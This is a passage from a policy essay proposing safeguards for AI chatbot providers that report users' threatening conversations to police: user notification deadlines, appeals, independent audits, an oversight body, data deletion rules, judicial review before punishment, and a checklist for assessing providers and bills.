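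If a user is never notified, the most likely reason is that nobody decided the danger was over. Google's promise to notify users depends on someone telling it that the danger has passed. A fixed deadline would work better. The provider would notify the user after 90 days unless police asked in writing for more time, and a judge would have to approve any second extension.

Even a judge's approval can become routine. In the first half of 2025, 77.3% of American requests to Meta came with an order not to tell the user, compared with 32% of those to Microsoft in the second half. The two companies may receive different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't prove that either figure is too high. But if courts extended secrecy for referrals as often as they impose it on Meta, fewer than a quarter of reported users would be told on time.

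### Appeal

Users can already appeal against bans. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, just over a tenth of those appealed. The bans covered every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so the figures don't show how often Anthropic misjudges threats.

A successful appeal against a referral can require the provider to send a correction to every agency that received the report, reopen the account and count the case as a mistake, but police will still know what the report said. A novelist reported for writing fiction, for example, could send the manuscript as evidence. Someone other than the person who made the referral should hear the appeal, and at 200 referrals a quarter the extra work would be small.

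The accused user also needs the whole exchange, including the chatbot's replies. The Brazilian lawyer's complaint is serious because a violent message reads differently if the chatbot had proposed a crime story or had been encouraging the user for weeks. Providers should send police little more than the police need, which includes a few replies on either side of a threat. The user should be able to get the rest.

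An appeal is useless to someone who doesn't know about the referral, so this control depends on notice.

### Outside audit

Appeals come only from people whom the provider reported. Someone therefore has to review cases without complaints to find the dangerous users whom the provider did not report.

An auditor could take a random sample of the provider's files and have trained assessors judge the cases again without seeing the original decisions. Random sampling works well for finding common mistakes but badly for rare ones. If the auditor rereads 300 cases that staff chose not to refer and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. For a provider that had dismissed 20,000 cases, that would mean up to 200 people who should have been referred. The auditor should therefore also read every case on which staff disagreed, which would have included Van Rootselaar's if The Wall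 Street Journal's account is right.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle to an audit than money. Reading 300 cases at half an hour each takes one person 150 hours, or about a month. It also means that another stranger reads private conversations, most of them by harmless people. The auditor can work on the provider's own systems with names removed, but a long chat may still identify its author.

An audit can also fail because the provider controls it. If the provider picks the cases, it will show the auditor its best work. If it can also end the contract, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Even Ring's auditors agreed to leave out some figures. A law should let the auditor choose the cases and publish the error rates without the provider's consent.

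### An independent oversight body

An auditor can describe a problem but can't order anyone to fix it, and will usually see only the provider's half of a case. A public oversight body could demand files from both the provider and the police. It could then match the names of known attackers against accounts and learn what happened to the people reported. It could also compare the grounds for referral from year to year, the job de Mello Barreto suggests giving to independent boards, and take complaints from people who suspect but can't prove that a provider reported them.

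A body that oversees both providers and police would need legal power over both. A regulator that can fine a provider, like the one proposed in Canada's Bill C-34, may have no authority to inspect police files, and a police complaints body may have no authority over a technology company.

Such a body would be most likely to go wrong after a massacre, when politicians and the public would ask only why the provider had missed the attacker, and the easy response would be to lower the threshold for referrals. Requiring the body to publish wrongful referrals alongside missed attackers would show the harm a lower threshold can do. The body would also have to limit what it keeps, or it would become another store of people's worst thoughts.

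### Deletion and limits on later use

In the Brazilian case, OpenAI, the FBI, a ministry and local investigators may all have copies of the man's messages. Whoever passes on a referral therefore has to include a deadline for deleting the messages, and each agency should confirm that it has complied. The deadline must fall after the user has been notified and has had time to appeal, because otherwise the evidence of a mistake would be deleted before he knew about it.

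Deletion can also destroy useful evidence. Two threats made three years apart may be more worrying than either alone, but police who had deleted the first would see only the second. A legislature could allow longer storage when officers found a real danger and require prompt deletion when they found none. Police who need a provider's copy for a case can ask it to preserve the data while they seek a warrant. Anthropic received seven such requests in late 2025, covering 29 accounts.

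An officer's own notes are harder to remove than copies of the chat. A summary such as "threatened to kill father" may leave out the joke that came before the remark and stay in a police database long after the chat is deleted. The deletion rule has to cover summaries too.

Limits on use govern what police may do in the meantime. De Mello Barreto's strict limit, designed for catastrophic misuse, probably goes too far for ordinary threats, since few people would want an officer to ignore a conversation about abusing a child. An exception for a short list of serious offences would be reasonable. Because it would be tempting to lengthen the list, any addition should require a new law.

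Such limits are hard to enforce. An officer who learns of a drug sale from a referred chat can watch the address, arrest the seller and never mention the chat in court. A log of who opened the referral would help a defence lawyer discover this, if a judge let the lawyer see the log.

### A judge's approval before punishment

Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge review a case before the state punishes a user for the conversation itself. The proposal follows an American rule that bars prosecutors from using a patient's drug or alcohol treatment records against him without his consent or a court order. The judge could ask whether the referral was justified and whether the user did anything beyond writing, such as preparing an attack.

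Under this rule, the woman in Florida would get a hearing on whether she had really bought a gun or taken any other step. Deputies could still have gone to her home that day. The rule therefore reduces safety only slightly, though it would delay some prosecutions and might end others that rest only on frightening words.

The hearing would be a formality if the judge heard only from the prosecutor, so the user's lawyer should attend and have a copy of the full conversation. The hearing should also come early, because many American defendants plead guilty before trial, and the threat of a charge can lead to a guilty plea even if the evidence would later have been excluded. The Brazilian spent 54 days in custody, and Rijo mentions no conviction. Detention before trial isn't formally a punishment, so a rule that covered only punishment wouldn't have helped him. Requiring approval within a few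 days of an arrest would have helped him more.

### A checklist

These questions are for judging a provider's scheme:

- Do all its public documents give the same referral threshold, and do they name the facts that count?
- Does a person read the conversation before every referral, and write down the reasons for not referring as well as for referring?
- Does it apply the same threshold to threats against its own staff?
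- What were the median and longest times from flag to referral last quarter?
- Does it publish the cases it dismissed and the attackers it missed, or only its referrals?
- On what date does a reported user find out, and who can postpone it?
- If police clear the user, who corrects the record, and does the ban end?
- Can an outside auditor choose the cases and publish the results?

A bill needs some further questions:

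- Does it penalize a careless process, or every wrong prediction? The second will flood the police.
- Can a provider reduce its duties by looking at less?
- Does it order providers to scan? If so, it probably turns a private search into a government one.
- Must police report outcomes, delete what they don't need and stay within a fixed list of uses? A bill that binds only companies leaves out half the system.
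- Who pays a harmless person whose door the police broke down?
- Does a judge have to approve before the state punishes someone for the chat alone, and does that happen before a long detention?
- Will the law expire unless legislators renew it, and will they have the figures to decide?
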